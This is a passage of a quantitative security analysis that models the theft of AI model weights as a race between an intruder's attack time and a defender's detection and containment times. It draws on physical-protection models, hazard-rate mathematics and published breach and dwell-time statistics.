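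The exercise then improves the site in stages. Cutting the average response time to 90 seconds moves the critical detection point to the next barrier, the vehicle doors, and raises P_I to 0.88. Adding two minutes of delay around the plutonium raises P_I to 0.99. An extra sensor on the inner fence then makes no visible difference, because the existing sensors already detect nearly every attack in time.

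### Delay before the alarm

The result that three extra hours in the first stage achieve nothing conflicts with the constant-hazard model. If the four fixed stages are kept but the intruder faces a constant hazard of being stopped, μ, of 0.1 per hour, the theft succeeds in e^(−1.1), or 33 per cent, of attempts. Adding three hours to any stage reduces this to 25 per cent.

The two models differ on whether extra time raises the intruder's risk of discovery. In the EASI example, the alarm depends on an event, such as a door opening, so an intruder who has got past it undetected can linger safely. Under a constant hazard, each further hour brings another chance of discovery. Sandia's principle that delay is effective only after detection is right for a door sensor, but too strict for a security team that keeps searching its logs.

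A combined model can cover both views. In this model, the hazard of detection is δ while the intruder is in a monitored stage and zero elsewhere, and containment still takes a fixed time R. If the stage times are also fixed, the intruder wins by staying undetected until the critical detection point, T_A − R. The probability of theft is therefore e^(−δh), where h is the number of monitored hours before that point. The table uses δ = 0.2 per hour and compares the results with those for alarms at the start of each stage.

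| Where the defender can detect the intruder | Theft probability | With 3 more hours in the first stage | With 3 more hours in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of each stage only | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| Throughout all four stages | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| Throughout the first stage only | 30% | 17% | 30% |
| Throughout the second, third and fourth stages | 67% | 67% | 37% |

Extra time in a monitored stage helps by exposing the intruder to detection for longer. Extra time in a later stage moves the critical detection point later in the attack, so alarms that used to come too late now come in time. The last stage is a poor place to add delay in the third row, where every possible alarm was already early enough, but a good one in the fourth, where the defender could previously use only two hours of monitoring. Delay therefore helps only if the defender can detect the intruder before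 or during it, with time left to respond.

Rivera and colleagues note that an adversary may do best to avoid detection up to the critical detection point and then work as fast as possible. If the only alarms are at the start of each stage, taking longer over the early stages does not increase the intruder's risk of detection. The probability of interruption falls from 75 to 19 per cent if an extra week of preparation cuts the first two alarm probabilities from 50 to 10 per cent each. Continuous monitoring makes that week riskier if it covers the place where the intruder is preparing, but it has no effect on preparation outside the developer's network.

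### From guards to computer networks

The delays in EASI come from timed tests of people breaking through barriers. Practice complicates even these measurements. Rivera and colleagues point out that testers get faster over repeated trials, while a real adversary usually has one attempt at the real site. An adversary can rehearse on a mock-up, but may not know how closely it resembles the real site.

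A network intruder has a better mock-up, because they can install the same commercial software on their own machines and practise there without setting off the developer's alarms. Suppose rehearsal halves the last three stages of the four-stage theft, to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 hours. The second alarm then leaves 2.5 hours for a 3-hour containment, so only the first alarm comes early enough, and the chance of interrupting the theft falls from 75 to 50 per cent. An intruder's unfamiliarity with a product therefore causes less delay than tests on unprepared people suggest. Practice helps less against systems that the developer built in-house, and it does not get round an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave per unit of time.

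Bennett and Sasser's older formula applies the probability c separately to each alarm, so a later sensor can still alert the guards if the first message gets lost. The newer formula from Rivera and colleagues applies c only once, to the first detection, so P_I can never exceed c. *Path Analysis* reports a P_I of 0.99 with c at 0.97, which is possible only with the older formula. If c is 0.8 in the four-stage theft, the older formula gives a 64 per cent chance of interruption, rising to 87 per cent with three more hours in the last stage. The newer formula gives 60 and 75 per cent. It often seems more accurate for computer networks, because analysts who have stopped reading a noisy alert channel will probably miss the second alarm for the same reason as the first.

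An alarm can also come too late if no one reads it promptly. If an alert at the start of stage 2 waits in a queue for 6 hours, containment ends 9 hours after the alert, and only an alarm in stage 1 leaves that much time. Neither p_i nor c includes this wait, so the analyst has to add it to the response time.

Physical thieves still have to leave the site, which gives the guards extra time. *Path Analysis* includes a theft of nuclear fuel rods in which the thieves break through a vault wall, with a 90 per cent chance of detection, and then have 261 seconds of work left, including 140 to leave the site. The guards need 146 seconds, so an alarm at the wall gives them enough time. It would not if the race ended when the thieves had the rods in hand, because only 121 seconds would remain. Thieves of model weights have no further escape to make once a complete copy has left the network, and shutting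 them out at that point does not recover it.

In *Critical Infrastructure Systems of Systems Assessment Methodology*, DePoy, Phelan and colleagues (2006) tried to combine physical and cyber attacks in one assessment for Sandia while keeping its principle of detect, delay and respond. They use EASI for the physical part. For the cyber part, they score how likely each of six categories of attacker is to defeat each of eight kinds of protection, such as authentication, cryptography and log monitoring. They count time as one of the attacker's resources. For example, they consider an attacker with only months available unlikely to crack strong passwords that change often. But they do not compare the attacker's remaining time with the defender's response time, so the cyber part has no critical detection point.

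Response still has a large effect on DePoy and colleagues' scores for logging. Every category of attacker is certain to win if nobody reads the logs, or if a trained person reads them but doesn't respond in time. A timely response always stops the weakest attackers but never the strongest, because the strongest can use methods that leave nothing visible in the logs or bribe the person watching. In a race model, those attackers belong to the undetected fraction, q, and no amount of delay would stop them. DePoy and colleagues say that their scores for the timely response need further study, so the numbers themselves are weak evidence.

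They also consider attacks that combine the two domains, and set a lock's delay to zero if the attacker has taken over the computer that controls it. Similarly, an intruder who gains administrator rights within a network may be able to switch off the logging that later alarms depend on, and may get through the later stages faster. EASI treats the steps as independent, so an analyst who measures each one separately could overestimate both detection and delay.

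Their final measure allows for recovery after a successful attack. It takes the larger of two scores, one for preventing an asset from failing and the other for limiting the consequences. This makes sense for a water utility, which may be able to restore service before anyone is harmed. A developer can rebuild its servers after its weights are stolen, but the thief still has the copy, so nearly all the protection has to come from prevention.

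### Distributions instead of single delays

The normal distribution is convenient, but Rivera and colleagues object that it allows negative task times. This hardly matters for a stage whose standard deviation is a third of its mean, because the chance of a negative time is about 0.1 per cent. If the standard deviation equals the mean, as it does when a stage's duration is exponentially distributed, the normal distribution gives a 16 per cent chance of a negative time. The total time for many independent steps is closer to normal, but few steps may remain after the critical detection point.

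Rivera and colleagues instead use a lognormal distribution, which has no negative values and allows for occasional very long times. They estimate it with Bayesian statistics, starting from a rough prior for each task and updating it with test results. They demonstrate the method on real tests of seven barriers, which they don't identify for security reasons. Getting through all seven takes 28 tasks. Most tasks had three to five trials, and some had only one.

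The traditional calculation adds up the average times to get 3,227 seconds, then allows 50 per cent either way, for a range of 1,614 to 4,841 seconds. The new method gives a median of 3,453 seconds and a 95 per cent range of 2,295 to 14,311 seconds. The lower end matters most to the defender. Guards who needed 2,000 seconds after an alarm at the first barrier would arrive too late in the traditional worst case, but by the new estimate they would arrive in time in more than 97 per cent of attacks.

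The traditional minimum is so low because it assumes that the adversary is unusually quick at all 28 tasks. Dividing the work into more tasks adds more such assumptions. Rivera and colleagues give the example of blowing a hole in a wall. A cautious estimate for the whole job may be much longer than the sum of cautious estimates for setting the charge, retreating, detonating it, waiting for the debris to settle, approaching the hole and clearing it. An analyst who splits a network intrusion into dozens of small steps would face the same problem.

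The upper end of the new range is less reliable. The time for the third barrier alone ranges from 1,303 to 10,928 seconds, and Rivera and colleagues attribute this uncertainty partly to the small number of tests. Some of the range therefore comes from not knowing the typical times, and more testing might narrow it without making any barrier stronger.

They also allow for mistakes that end an attack, such as a tool that fails to start or an explosion that brings down the building. They multiply the adversary's chance of beating the guards by the chance of making no such mistake. This adds some of Lohn's blockade to a model of delay. If each stage of the four-stage theft had a 5 per cent chance of failing for good, the theft probability would fall from 25 to 20 per cent.

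A developer could collect similar data by timing a red team, people it pays to attack its own network, but the times would depend heavily on who was in the team. In *Capturing the uncertainty in adversary attack simulations*, Darby, Berry and Brooks use probability distributions for chance variation in detection and delay when the adversary's resources are given, and treat uncertainty about those resources separately. A skilled team may well be quick at every task, so adding up fast times for every task is more realistic for a known expert than for an unknown intruder. Suppose a developer would interrupt 95 per cent of thefts by a criminal group but 35 per cent of those by a state intelligence service. If each is equally likely to attack, the average is 65 per cent, but a developer deciding whether it can withstand the intelligence service needs the 35 per cent figure.

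## Why average detection and response times can mislead

Even when the attack time and the defender's time both average 10 days, the theft probability P can be almost anything between 0 and 1, depending on how individual times vary around those averages.

### Variable attack times

When the hazard of being stopped, μ, is constant, an attack that takes exactly t days succeeds with probability e^(−μt). If attack times vary, P is the average of this quantity over all the lengths the attack might have. With E for the average,

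P = E[e^(−μT_A)] ≥ e^(−μE[T_A]).

The right-hand side is the chance of success for an attack that always takes the average time. Variation in attack time raises P above this value because e^(−μt) falls steeply at first, then flattens. With μ at 0.1 per day, shortening a 10-day attack by 5 days raises the intruder's chance by 24 percentage points, while lengthening it by 5 days lowers the chance by only 14. An intruder who is equally likely to need 5 days or 15 therefore succeeds 41 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for one who always needs 10. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a function's values is at least its value at the average if its graph curves upwards.

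The same inequality explains why P is higher when the length of an attack varies more around the same average. For an attack that averages 10 days, P is 0.37 if the length is fixed, 0.40 if the attack has five equal exponential stages (a standard deviation of 4.5 days) and 0.50 if it has one (10 days). When the spread is modest, variation raises P by a fraction of about μ² × Var(T_A)/2, where Var is the square of the standard deviation. For the five stages this is 10 per cent, which accounts for the rise from 0.37 to 0.40.

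A wider spread in attack times can change P much more. Suppose nine intruders in ten have bought a working administrator password and need exactly 1 day, while the tenth has not bought one and needs 91 days. The average attack still takes 10 days, but P is 0.81.

A few very long attacks can even make the average infinite without making theft unlikely. *Mortality, Redundancy, and Diversity in Stochastic Search* (2015) calculates how often a searcher wandering at random along a line reaches its target before dying, given a constant hazard of death. P is calculated in the same way. If the searchers never died, the average search would take infinitely long. But if half of those searches would end within 10 days, 39 per cent of searchers would still reach the target with a hazard of death of 0.1 per day.

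Variation in attack time does not help every intruder. The argument holds only if S_D(t), the probability that the defender is still unfinished at time t, curves upwards, as it does when the hazard is constant or falling. Against a defender who always takes exactly 12 days, a fixed 10-day attack always succeeds, while an attack with five exponential stages averaging 10 days in total succeeds only 71 per cent of the time. If the defender always takes 8 days, the fixed attack never succeeds, while the variable one succeeds 37 per cent of the time.

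Averages can also mislead because intruders differ. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* uses Jensen's inequality to show that replacing tasks of varied difficulty with tasks of average difficulty exaggerates what repeated attempts will achieve. Similarly, assuming that every intruder faces the average hazard exaggerates how often a defender will stop them. Suppose half of all intruders face a hazard of 0.19 per day and the other half 0.01. If all of them faced the average hazard of 0.1, a 10-day attack would succeed 37 per cent of the time, but it actually succeeds 53 per cent of the time. Using the average hazard also understates the defender's average time, giving 10 days when the two groups' times of 5 and 100 days average 53.

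### Two defenders with the same average

Now suppose the attack has a fixed length and two defenders both take an average of 10 days to stop an intrusion. The steady defender has a constant hazard of 0.1 per day. The uneven defender stops 90 per cent of intrusions in 1 day on average and the other 10 per cent in 91 days on average, with a constant hazard within each group.

A 10-day attack succeeds 37 per cent of the time against the steady defender and 9 per cent against the uneven one. For a 60-day attack, the figures are 0.2 and 5 per cent. The uneven defender does better against attacks shorter than about 26 days and worse against longer ones, so no single number can rank the two for every attack length. The median is also misleading, because it is 6.9 days for the steady defender and 0.8 for the uneven one, yet the steady defender does better against a 60-day attack.

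A developer may not even know its true average. If the uneven defender has recorded ten intrusions, there is a 35 per cent chance that none is from the slow group, in which case the recorded average will be close to 1 day. *MTTR* (2024), a blog post about computer outages, suggests asking whether a few long incidents account for most of the total disruption. If they do, a sample's average may be a poor guide to the true one. For the uneven defender, the slow tenth of intrusions accounts for 91 per cent of the total time.

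Long intrusions matter even more to a developer that has just finished training a model. In *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, Brooker (2026) explains the effect with outages of a web service. Half of them last less than 30 minutes, but one in a hundred lasts 10 hours or more. The average outage lasts just over an hour, but the outage a customer runs into lasts about 6 hours on average, because long outages affect more customers.

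The same applies to intruders who are already inside the network when new weights arrive. If intrusions begin at a constant rate, the average time the defender still needs to stop an intruder who is present at a random moment is E[T_D²]/(2E[T_D]). This is 10 days for the steady defender but 83 for the uneven one, whose current intruders nearly all belong to the slow group. Against the uneven defender, an intruder already inside has at least 10 more days in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for a new intruder. The low figure for new intruders is reassuring only if the network had no intruders when the weights arrived.

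Brooker also objects to trimmed averages, which leave out the most extreme cases. The uneven defender would average about 1 day without its slowest tenth of intrusions.

### Hazards that change during an intrusion

The uneven defender's hazard falls from 0.90 per day at first entry to 0.011 by day 10. When the hazard h_D(t) changes with elapsed time, an attack of length t succeeds with probability

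S_D(t) = exp(−∫₀^t h_D(u) du),

so the result depends on how much hazard has built up by then. The table compares five invented defenders who all average 10 days.

| How the hazard changes | Hazard on day 1 | Hazard on day 60 | 3-day attack succeeds | 10-day attack succeeds | 60-day attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (the steady defender) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 74% | 37% | 0.2% |
| Rises in proportion to time | 0.016 | 0.94 | 93% | 46% | under 0.01% |
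| Rises, then falls (log-normal) | 0.25 | 0.026 | 52% | 23% | 2.6% |
| Falls throughout (power law) | 0.25 | 0.023 | 49% | 19% | 2.1% |
| Falls, then levels off (the uneven defender) | 0.77 | 0.011 | 14% | 9% | 5.2% |

A rising hazard is plausible if the intruder's traces accumulate. In one of Lohn's models, every broken defence remains open to discovery, so the rate of discovery grows with the number broken. He recommends a constant hazard for intruders who cover their tracks after each step. A defender with a rising hazard is very good at stopping a slow theft but can do almost nothing about a quick one.

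In the log-normal case, the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution. According to Minitab's *Uses of the lognormal distribution to model reliability data*, the hazard rises quickly to a maximum and then declines. In the table, it peaks about half a day after entry. This pattern could describe a team that needs a few hours to work through its alerts and then turns to newer ones.

The power-law defender is still unfinished after t days with probability (1 + t/5)^(−1.5), so the hazard is 1.5/(5 + t) and keeps falling towards zero. *Are human interactivity times lognormal?* (2016) points out that a log-normal tail falls much faster than a power-law one. But in the table the two have similar results even for a 60-day attack. The power-law defender is about twice as likely as the log-normal one to be unfinished after a year, and about six times as likely after three years. For most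 thefts, choosing between these two curves therefore matters less than recognising that the hazard is not constant. *measuring incidents*, a review of outage statistics, reports that durations look log-normal at some organisations but not at others, so a developer cannot assume a particular shape.

Comparing the median time with the mean is a quick check for a constant hazard. If the hazard is constant, times follow an exponential distribution, and formulas from the US standards institute NIST put the median at 69 per cent of the mean. In the California breach reports collected by Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, the median time to identify a breach is 20 days and the mean is 102, a ratio of about 20 per cent. Such a low ratio suggests that the hazard falls over time. Researchers still use constant hazards in their models. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy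 Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) has a defender who returns at random times with a constant rate. The intruder also completes steps at a constant rate, so the product formula for n equal stages gives the chance of completing n steps before the defender returns.

The overall hazard can fall even if no individual intruder becomes harder to catch. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of people released from prison, who as a group reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been free. This can happen even if nobody's risk changes, because those most likely to reoffend do so early and leave the group. Likewise, the uneven defender's hazard against each intruder is constant, but the overall hazard falls because the loud intruders are caught early.

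A developer needs only the overall curve to predict P for an attack of known length, but the reason for the curve's shape matters if the developer wants to change something. Suppose it rebuilds every machine after 30 days, so that any remaining intruders have to break in again. If each intruder becomes harder to find the longer they stay, the rebuild restores the high hazard of the first day. If the remaining intruders were quiet from the start, they face the same hazard as before, 0.011 per day. Vaupel and Yashin warn that relying on the overall pattern alone can lead to wrong policies when an intervention depends on how individuals respond.

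They also describe populations in which one group is immune. If the hazard rises steadily for everyone else, the overall hazard rises at first and then falls towards zero as the immune make up more of those who remain. A developer's security team may become more likely to find each detectable intruder the longer that intruder stays, yet never find the others. The developer's records could then show this pattern, and the developer could wrongly conclude that its team loses interest in old intrusions.

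### Intrusions the defender would never notice

The undetected fraction, q, is the share of intrusions in this immune group. If these intruders always finish eventually, then

P = q + (1 − q) × P_race,

where P_race is the theft probability among the intrusions that the defender would notice sooner or later. In the running example P_race is 0.40, so a q of 10 per cent raises P to 0.46. Making the defender ten times faster cuts P_race to 0.004, but P only to 0.104. However fast detection becomes, P cannot fall below q.

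When q is above zero, the average of D over all intrusions is infinite, so a mean time to detect covers only the intrusions that the defender noticed. In physics, *Search and escape of mortal random walkers* (2024) cautions that when searchers may die, the average search time likewise covers only those that reach the target.

Because of this, better detection can make the average worse. Suppose a defender notices 80 of 100 intrusions, each after 5 days, and never notices the other 20. A new tool finds 15 of those 20, each after 40 days. The mean time to detect rises from 5 days to 10.5, while q falls from 20 to 5 per cent. If containment is immediate, P for a 60-day attack also falls from 20 to 5 per cent, but P for a 10-day attack stays at 20 per cent because the new detections come too late. A manager with a target for the mean time to detect would have a reason to reject the tool. Vaupel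 and Yashin give several examples of progress that looks like failure because the mix of survivors has changed.

The average can also be too low when every intrusion is detectable. Suppose that in the running example the developer records only the intrusions it stops before the theft. These last 4.4 days on average, while the defender's time averages 10 days, because the intruder usually completes the theft before a slow response is finished. *Slowest first passage times, redundancy, and menopause timing* (2022) describes the same effect in searchers that may become inactive, which filters out the slow searches. An analyst who set μ to 1/4.4 per day would calculate P as 0.15 instead of 0.40.

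Intrusions that the defender would never notice are also hard to distinguish from those it would notice very late. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* constructs two models of repeated attempts that can represent daily sweeps of a network. In both, a sweep has an average 10 per cent chance of finding a given intruder. In one model, this chance varies smoothly between intruders and is never zero, so the defender eventually finds every intruder. In the other, it is 19 per cent for about half of the intruders and zero for the remaining 47 per cent.

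| Sweeps | Found if every intruder is detectable | Found if 47% are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 52% | 46% |
| 100 | 90% | 53% |

After ten sweeps, a developer would need many known intrusions to tell the models apart. This hardly matters for a ten-day theft, because an intruder who wouldn't be caught until the hundredth sweep is as safe as one who would never be caught. But it matters a great deal for an intruder prepared to wait months for the next AI model.

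### A minimum time to contain

Even if an alarm is instant, somebody has to decide that it is real and cut off the intruder's access. If the time this takes, R, is never shorter than r_0, then any attack shorter than r_0 succeeds, so P cannot fall below the probability that T_A is less than r_0. In Schwartau's network example, notifying somebody and getting them to where they can act takes 7 minutes, so an intruder who needs 5 minutes would succeed even if detection took no time.

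For a one-stage attack with rate λ, a constant hazard of detection δ and a containment time of exactly r_0,

P = 1 − [δ/(δ+λ)] × e^(−λr_0).

As detection gets faster, the fraction in brackets approaches 1 and P approaches 1 − e^(−λr_0). *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives an example in which containment takes 30 seconds. Instant detection would raise the defender's chance of preventing the harm only from 46 to 55 per cent.

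How much a minimum matters depends on the speed of the attack. If containment takes 3 days in the running example, instant detection would reduce P to 2 per cent, because five 2-day stages rarely take less than 3 days in total. If the intruder needed only half a day per stage, P would be 71 per cent even with instant detection.

A minimum defender time also changes P, even when the average stays the same. Suppose detection takes 7 days on average, with a constant hazard, and containment always takes 3. The defender still averages 10 days, but P for the five-stage theft is 0.44 instead of 0.40. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* calls this distribution a 2-parameter exponential, in which the chance that the defender is unfinished stays at 100 per cent until the minimum and then falls.

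### Which percentile to ask for

A developer worried about an attack of length t should estimate how often the defender's time, T_D, exceeds t, because that share is the probability of theft. To keep this probability to 5 per cent, the 95th percentile of T_D must be no longer than t, so that the defender finishes within t in at least 95 per cent of intrusions. For a 1 per cent limit, the 99th percentile must be no longer than t.

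For the five defenders who average 10 days, the 95th percentile is 20 days when the hazard rises in proportion to time, 30 when it is constant, 32 for the power law, 38 for the log-normal and 63 for the uneven defender. None of them would limit a 10-day theft's chance of success to 5 per cent. The uneven defender comes closest, at 9 per cent, even though its 95th percentile is the longest. The developer should therefore choose the attack length first, then compare defenders by the share of intrusions they contain within that time. If it is concerned about a range of lengths, it should use the shortest, because longer attacks cannot have a better chance against the same defender.

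The percentile has to cover every intrusion, including those the defender would never notice, whose time counts as infinite. If q, the share never noticed, is 6 per cent, the 95th percentile is infinite, however quickly the defender deals with the rest.

Separate percentiles for detection and containment are harder to use because they do not add up. Suppose D averages 8 days and R averages 2, each with a constant hazard. Their 90th percentiles are 18.4 and 4.6 days, which sum to 23 days. If D and R are independent, the 90th percentile of D + R is only 20.7 days, because slow detection and slow containment seldom coincide. If the same intruders are hard to find and hard to remove, it could be 23 days or longer. Whether or not D and R are independent, adding their 95th percentiles gives a time that D + R exceeds in at most 10 per cent of intrusions. The calculation is easier when containment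 always takes the same time r_0. For example, a 10-day attack and a 3-day containment leave 7 days for detection.

Estimating a high percentile takes more data than estimating an average seems to. With ten recorded intrusions, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them lies beyond the true 95th percentile. A developer would need 59 independent intrusions, all contained within 10 days, to be 95 per cent confident that it contains at least 95 per cent of similar ones in that time. Few developers will have that many real cases, and their records will omit any intrusions that nobody noticed. A red team can provide more intrusions, and the developer will know when each one started even if its defenders miss it, but again the results depend on who is in the team.

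## What recorded detection and response times show

A race model requires estimates of how long an attack takes, how long the defender takes to notice it, and how long containment takes after that. Published records of intrusions cover detection times fairly well, attack times only in fragments, and containment times hardly at all.

### Dwell times

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for its clients, has published figures every year since 2010 on dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present in a network before anyone detects them. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks the company investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers got hired under false identities. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that runs on network appliances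 where ordinary security software cannot, lasted 393 days on average.

For a developer worried about foreign intelligence services, 122 days is the more relevant figure. If the intruders in the espionage cases had been stealing weights and had needed less than four months, about half or more would have finished before anyone noticed.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) gives the full distribution for the 2024 cases. The last two columns of the table are calculated from it, counting six months as 182 days.

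| Time since first entry | Cases discovered in this period | Cases still undiscovered at the end of it | Average hazard of discovery per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 week | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0.086 |
| 8 to 30 days | 17.6% | 37.3% | 0.017 |
| 31 days to 6 months | 23.9% | 13.4% | 0.007 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5.9% | 7.5% | 0.003 |
| 1 to 5 years | 7.0% | 0.5% | 0.002 |
| Over 5 years | 0.5% | – | – |

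The hazard of detection in the first week is more than 40 times the hazard after the first year. If the hazard had been constant, with the same median of 11 days, only about one case in 100,000 would have lasted beyond six months, but 13 per cent did. The recorded times are much closer to those of the uneven defender, who catches most intruders quickly and the rest very slowly. They cannot show whether individual intruders become harder to find over time or some were harder to find from the start.

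Holm's 2014 study of more than 260,000 computers also counts against constant hazards, because log-normal and Pareto (power-law) distributions fitted the data better than exponential ones. The study measured the time until a computer's first detected intrusion and the gaps between later ones. These are times between attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about the stages within an attack.

If containment immediately followed discovery, a theft that took exactly 7 days would have succeeded in 55 per cent of the 2024 cases, and a 30-day theft in 37 per cent. Both figures leave out intrusions that nobody discovered. If the undetected fraction, q, were 20 per cent, the figures would rise to 64 and 50 per cent.

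### Who discovers the intrusion

The median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 days in 2023. The share of intrusions that victims learned of within a week rose from 15 per cent in 2018 to 45 per cent in 2024. Defenders have probably become faster, but part of the fall in dwell times may have another cause.

In 14 per cent of the 2024 cases, the intruder told the victim about the break-in, usually in a ransom note. The median dwell time was 5 days in those cases, 10 when the victim's own staff found the intruder, and 26 when an outside body such as the police alerted the victim. A ransom note normally arrives after the attack has succeeded, so the 5 days are an attack time, T_A, recorded as a detection time, D. More ransomware therefore shortens the median dwell time even if no defender notices anything sooner. Someone who steals weights to run the model quietly has no reason to send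 a note.

Mandiant attributes the recent rise in the median from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers, so the rise may not mean that defenders have become slower either. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups it observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024. Suppose that criminal intrusions have a median of 10 days and espionage a median of 122, each with a constant hazard of detection. Raising espionage from 8 to 16 per cent of cases would then move the overall median from 11.1 to 12.6 days, about half the rise that Mandiant recorded, even if defenders found each kind as quickly as before.

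Other figures for 2025 fit this reading. The share of organisations that found the intrusion themselves rose from 43 to 52 per cent. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, they took about nine days to find it, slightly less than the year before. When victims learned of the intrusion from somebody else, the median time rose from 11 days to 25.

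### How fast intruders move

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells software for detecting intruders, reports that criminal groups in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from first entry to a second machine, an interval called "breakout time". The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data began to leave the network within four minutes. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in making attacks look fast, and its announcement omits the number of intrusions and the spread of their times.

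The 29-minute breakout time covers only the beginning of an attack, so comparing it with a dwell time of 14 days can make the defender's position look worse than it is. In the running example, with five 2-day stages and a defender who averages 10 days, shortening one stage to 29 minutes raises the theft probability, P, from 0.40 to 0.48. Shortening all five raises it to 0.99. Breakout times are therefore alarming mainly if the later stages are equally quick, which can't be determined from records that stop when the attacker reaches a second machine.

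Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group. Mandiant found that the median time between entry and this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, so the 22 seconds is the time one piece of software takes to install another. In a case that Help Net Security describes, the second group began working by hand about 70 minutes after the infection, so a security team that acted on the first alert within an hour could still have intervened before then. Hand-offs of this kind occurred in 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

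Some widely quoted figures describe attackers' speed before the race starts. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026), the first scans for a newly announced software flaw come within 15 minutes of the announcement. Help Net Security reports Google's estimate that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of 7 days before a patch was available, compared with 63 days after in 2018. These figures are relevant to how often intruders get in, but they aren't part of T_A, which begins at first entry.

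| Recorded figure | When the clock starts | When it stops | What it measures in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time, median 14 days (Mandiant) | First entry | Discovery | D, for discovered intrusions |
| Breakout, average 29 minutes (CrowdStrike) | First entry | Move to a second machine | An early part of T_A |
| Hand-off, median 22 seconds (Mandiant) | First entry | Another group has access | An early part of T_A, for some criminal attacks |
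| Exploitation, average −7 days (Help Net Security) | Release of the patch | First exploitation | Nothing, since the race has not begun |

The sources disagree about how much AI contributes to this speed. CrowdStrike credits AI with accelerating attacks and reports an 89 per cent increase in activity by attackers who use it. Palo Alto Networks likewise says AI removes friction and lets intruders work on many targets at once. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. A change in how criminal groups work together is enough to explain the faster hand-offs, which supports Mandiant's caution. The cause of the shorter average breakout time is less clear. These figures all describe 2025, so they could understate what AI agents can do now.

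AI agents could have a large effect on a race even if they discover no new techniques. Halving the length of every stage in the running example raises P from 0.40 to 0.62. A developer can measure stage times by letting an AI agent attack a practice network. But if nobody is defending that network, the developer can't use the test to estimate μ, the hazard of being stopped. The agent may also be fast only because it uses methods that a real defender would notice.

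### Incidents with more than one recorded time

The VERIS Community Database, a public collection of breach reports, has separate fields for the time to data theft, discovery and containment, so an analyst could in principle compare the attacker's speed with the defender's in the same incident. When Farhang and Grossklags examined it in 2017, it held 5,856 reports, of which 1,795 involved hacking or malware. Only 150 of those had an exact discovery time. Discovery took 198 days on average in these cases, and 33 per cent were discovered within 60 days.

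These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and even for their time they may be too pessimistic. Farhang and Grossklags had to leave out another 175 reports that gave the discovery time only as a unit, such as "minutes" or "months". Many of those discoveries were probably quick, since 14 of the 34 incidents that they list with a containment time give the discovery time only as "seconds" or "minutes". The share discovered within 60 days would be 69 per cent instead of 33 if all 175 discoveries came within that time, and 15 per cent if none did.

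The containment times are harder to interpret. The 58 recorded times average about 10 days, with a maximum of 90. The database defines containment time as running from the initial compromise, so it should never be shorter than the discovery time. But it is shorter in 15 of the 18 listed incidents with exact values for both. In one of them, discovery took six years and containment two days. Farhang and Grossklags suspect that many people entered the time their organisation spent recovering. If so, some entries are close to R, the time from recognition to containment, possibly with repairs included, while others are D + R, and the average estimates neither R nor D + R.

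With a better definition, teams would still have trouble knowing when containment has happened. Kutscher reports that backdoors such as BRICKSTORM routinely survive both standard clean-up and reboots, so a team may close a case, and record R, too early.

Exact times for the theft of data are rarer still, with five among the 1,795 hacking and malware reports. Four of these incidents also have an exact discovery time:

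| Incident | First data taken after | Discovered after |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | 7 days | 10 days |
| July 2013 | 2 days | 15 days |
| November 2013 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| April 2015 | 2 months | 1 year |

The intruder was first in all four cases, but this is not evidence that intruders always win, because the table could only include intrusions in which data were stolen. The times are also shorter than T_A, because they end when the first data leave the network, whereas T_A runs until the model weights have been completely copied.

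### Intrusions that never enter the records

Dwell-time statistics have a different gap, because they include only intrusions that somebody has discovered. The 2024 distribution is therefore compatible with any value of q below 100 per cent. Estimating q requires a list of intrusions that does not depend on the defender noticing them.

Tests can provide such a list. Farhang and Grossklags cite one by the security company Damballa, which scanned more than 200,000 malware samples with a leading antivirus program over six months. The program missed almost half of them on the day they arrived and still missed 15 per cent after 180 days. Damballa could count the misses because it already knew the samples were malicious, and a red-team exercise can use the same method. The 15 per cent is not an estimate of q for a network intrusion, where a defender has more evidence than a single file.

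Defenders who discover an intrusion may still be unable to tell when it began. Mandiant warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, far less than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasts, and that some intruders erase logs or disguise when they changed a file. Suppose dwell times are exponentially distributed with an average of 100 days, and logs go back only 90 days. If investigators date older intrusions from the first surviving log, the measured average would be 59 days. If they leave those intrusions out, it would be 38 days. A developer that keeps logs for less time could therefore appear to detect intrusions faster.

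Growth in the number of attacks can also shorten recorded dwell times. Mandiant groups cases by the year it investigated them, regardless of when they began. If the number of break-ins of a certain kind doubles every year, those discovered today after 393 days began when such attacks were less than half as common as they are now. Slow discoveries are therefore underrepresented, and the average dwell time looks shorter than it would if one followed all the break-ins from a single year until they were discovered.

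A developer's own records may have a further bias. If they cover only the attacks the defender stopped before completion, the defender looks faster than it is, as in the running example. If the attack time and the defender's time, T_D, are independent and exponentially distributed, and both average 10 days, the recorded values of T_D average 5 days, because the race lasts 5 days on average whoever wins.

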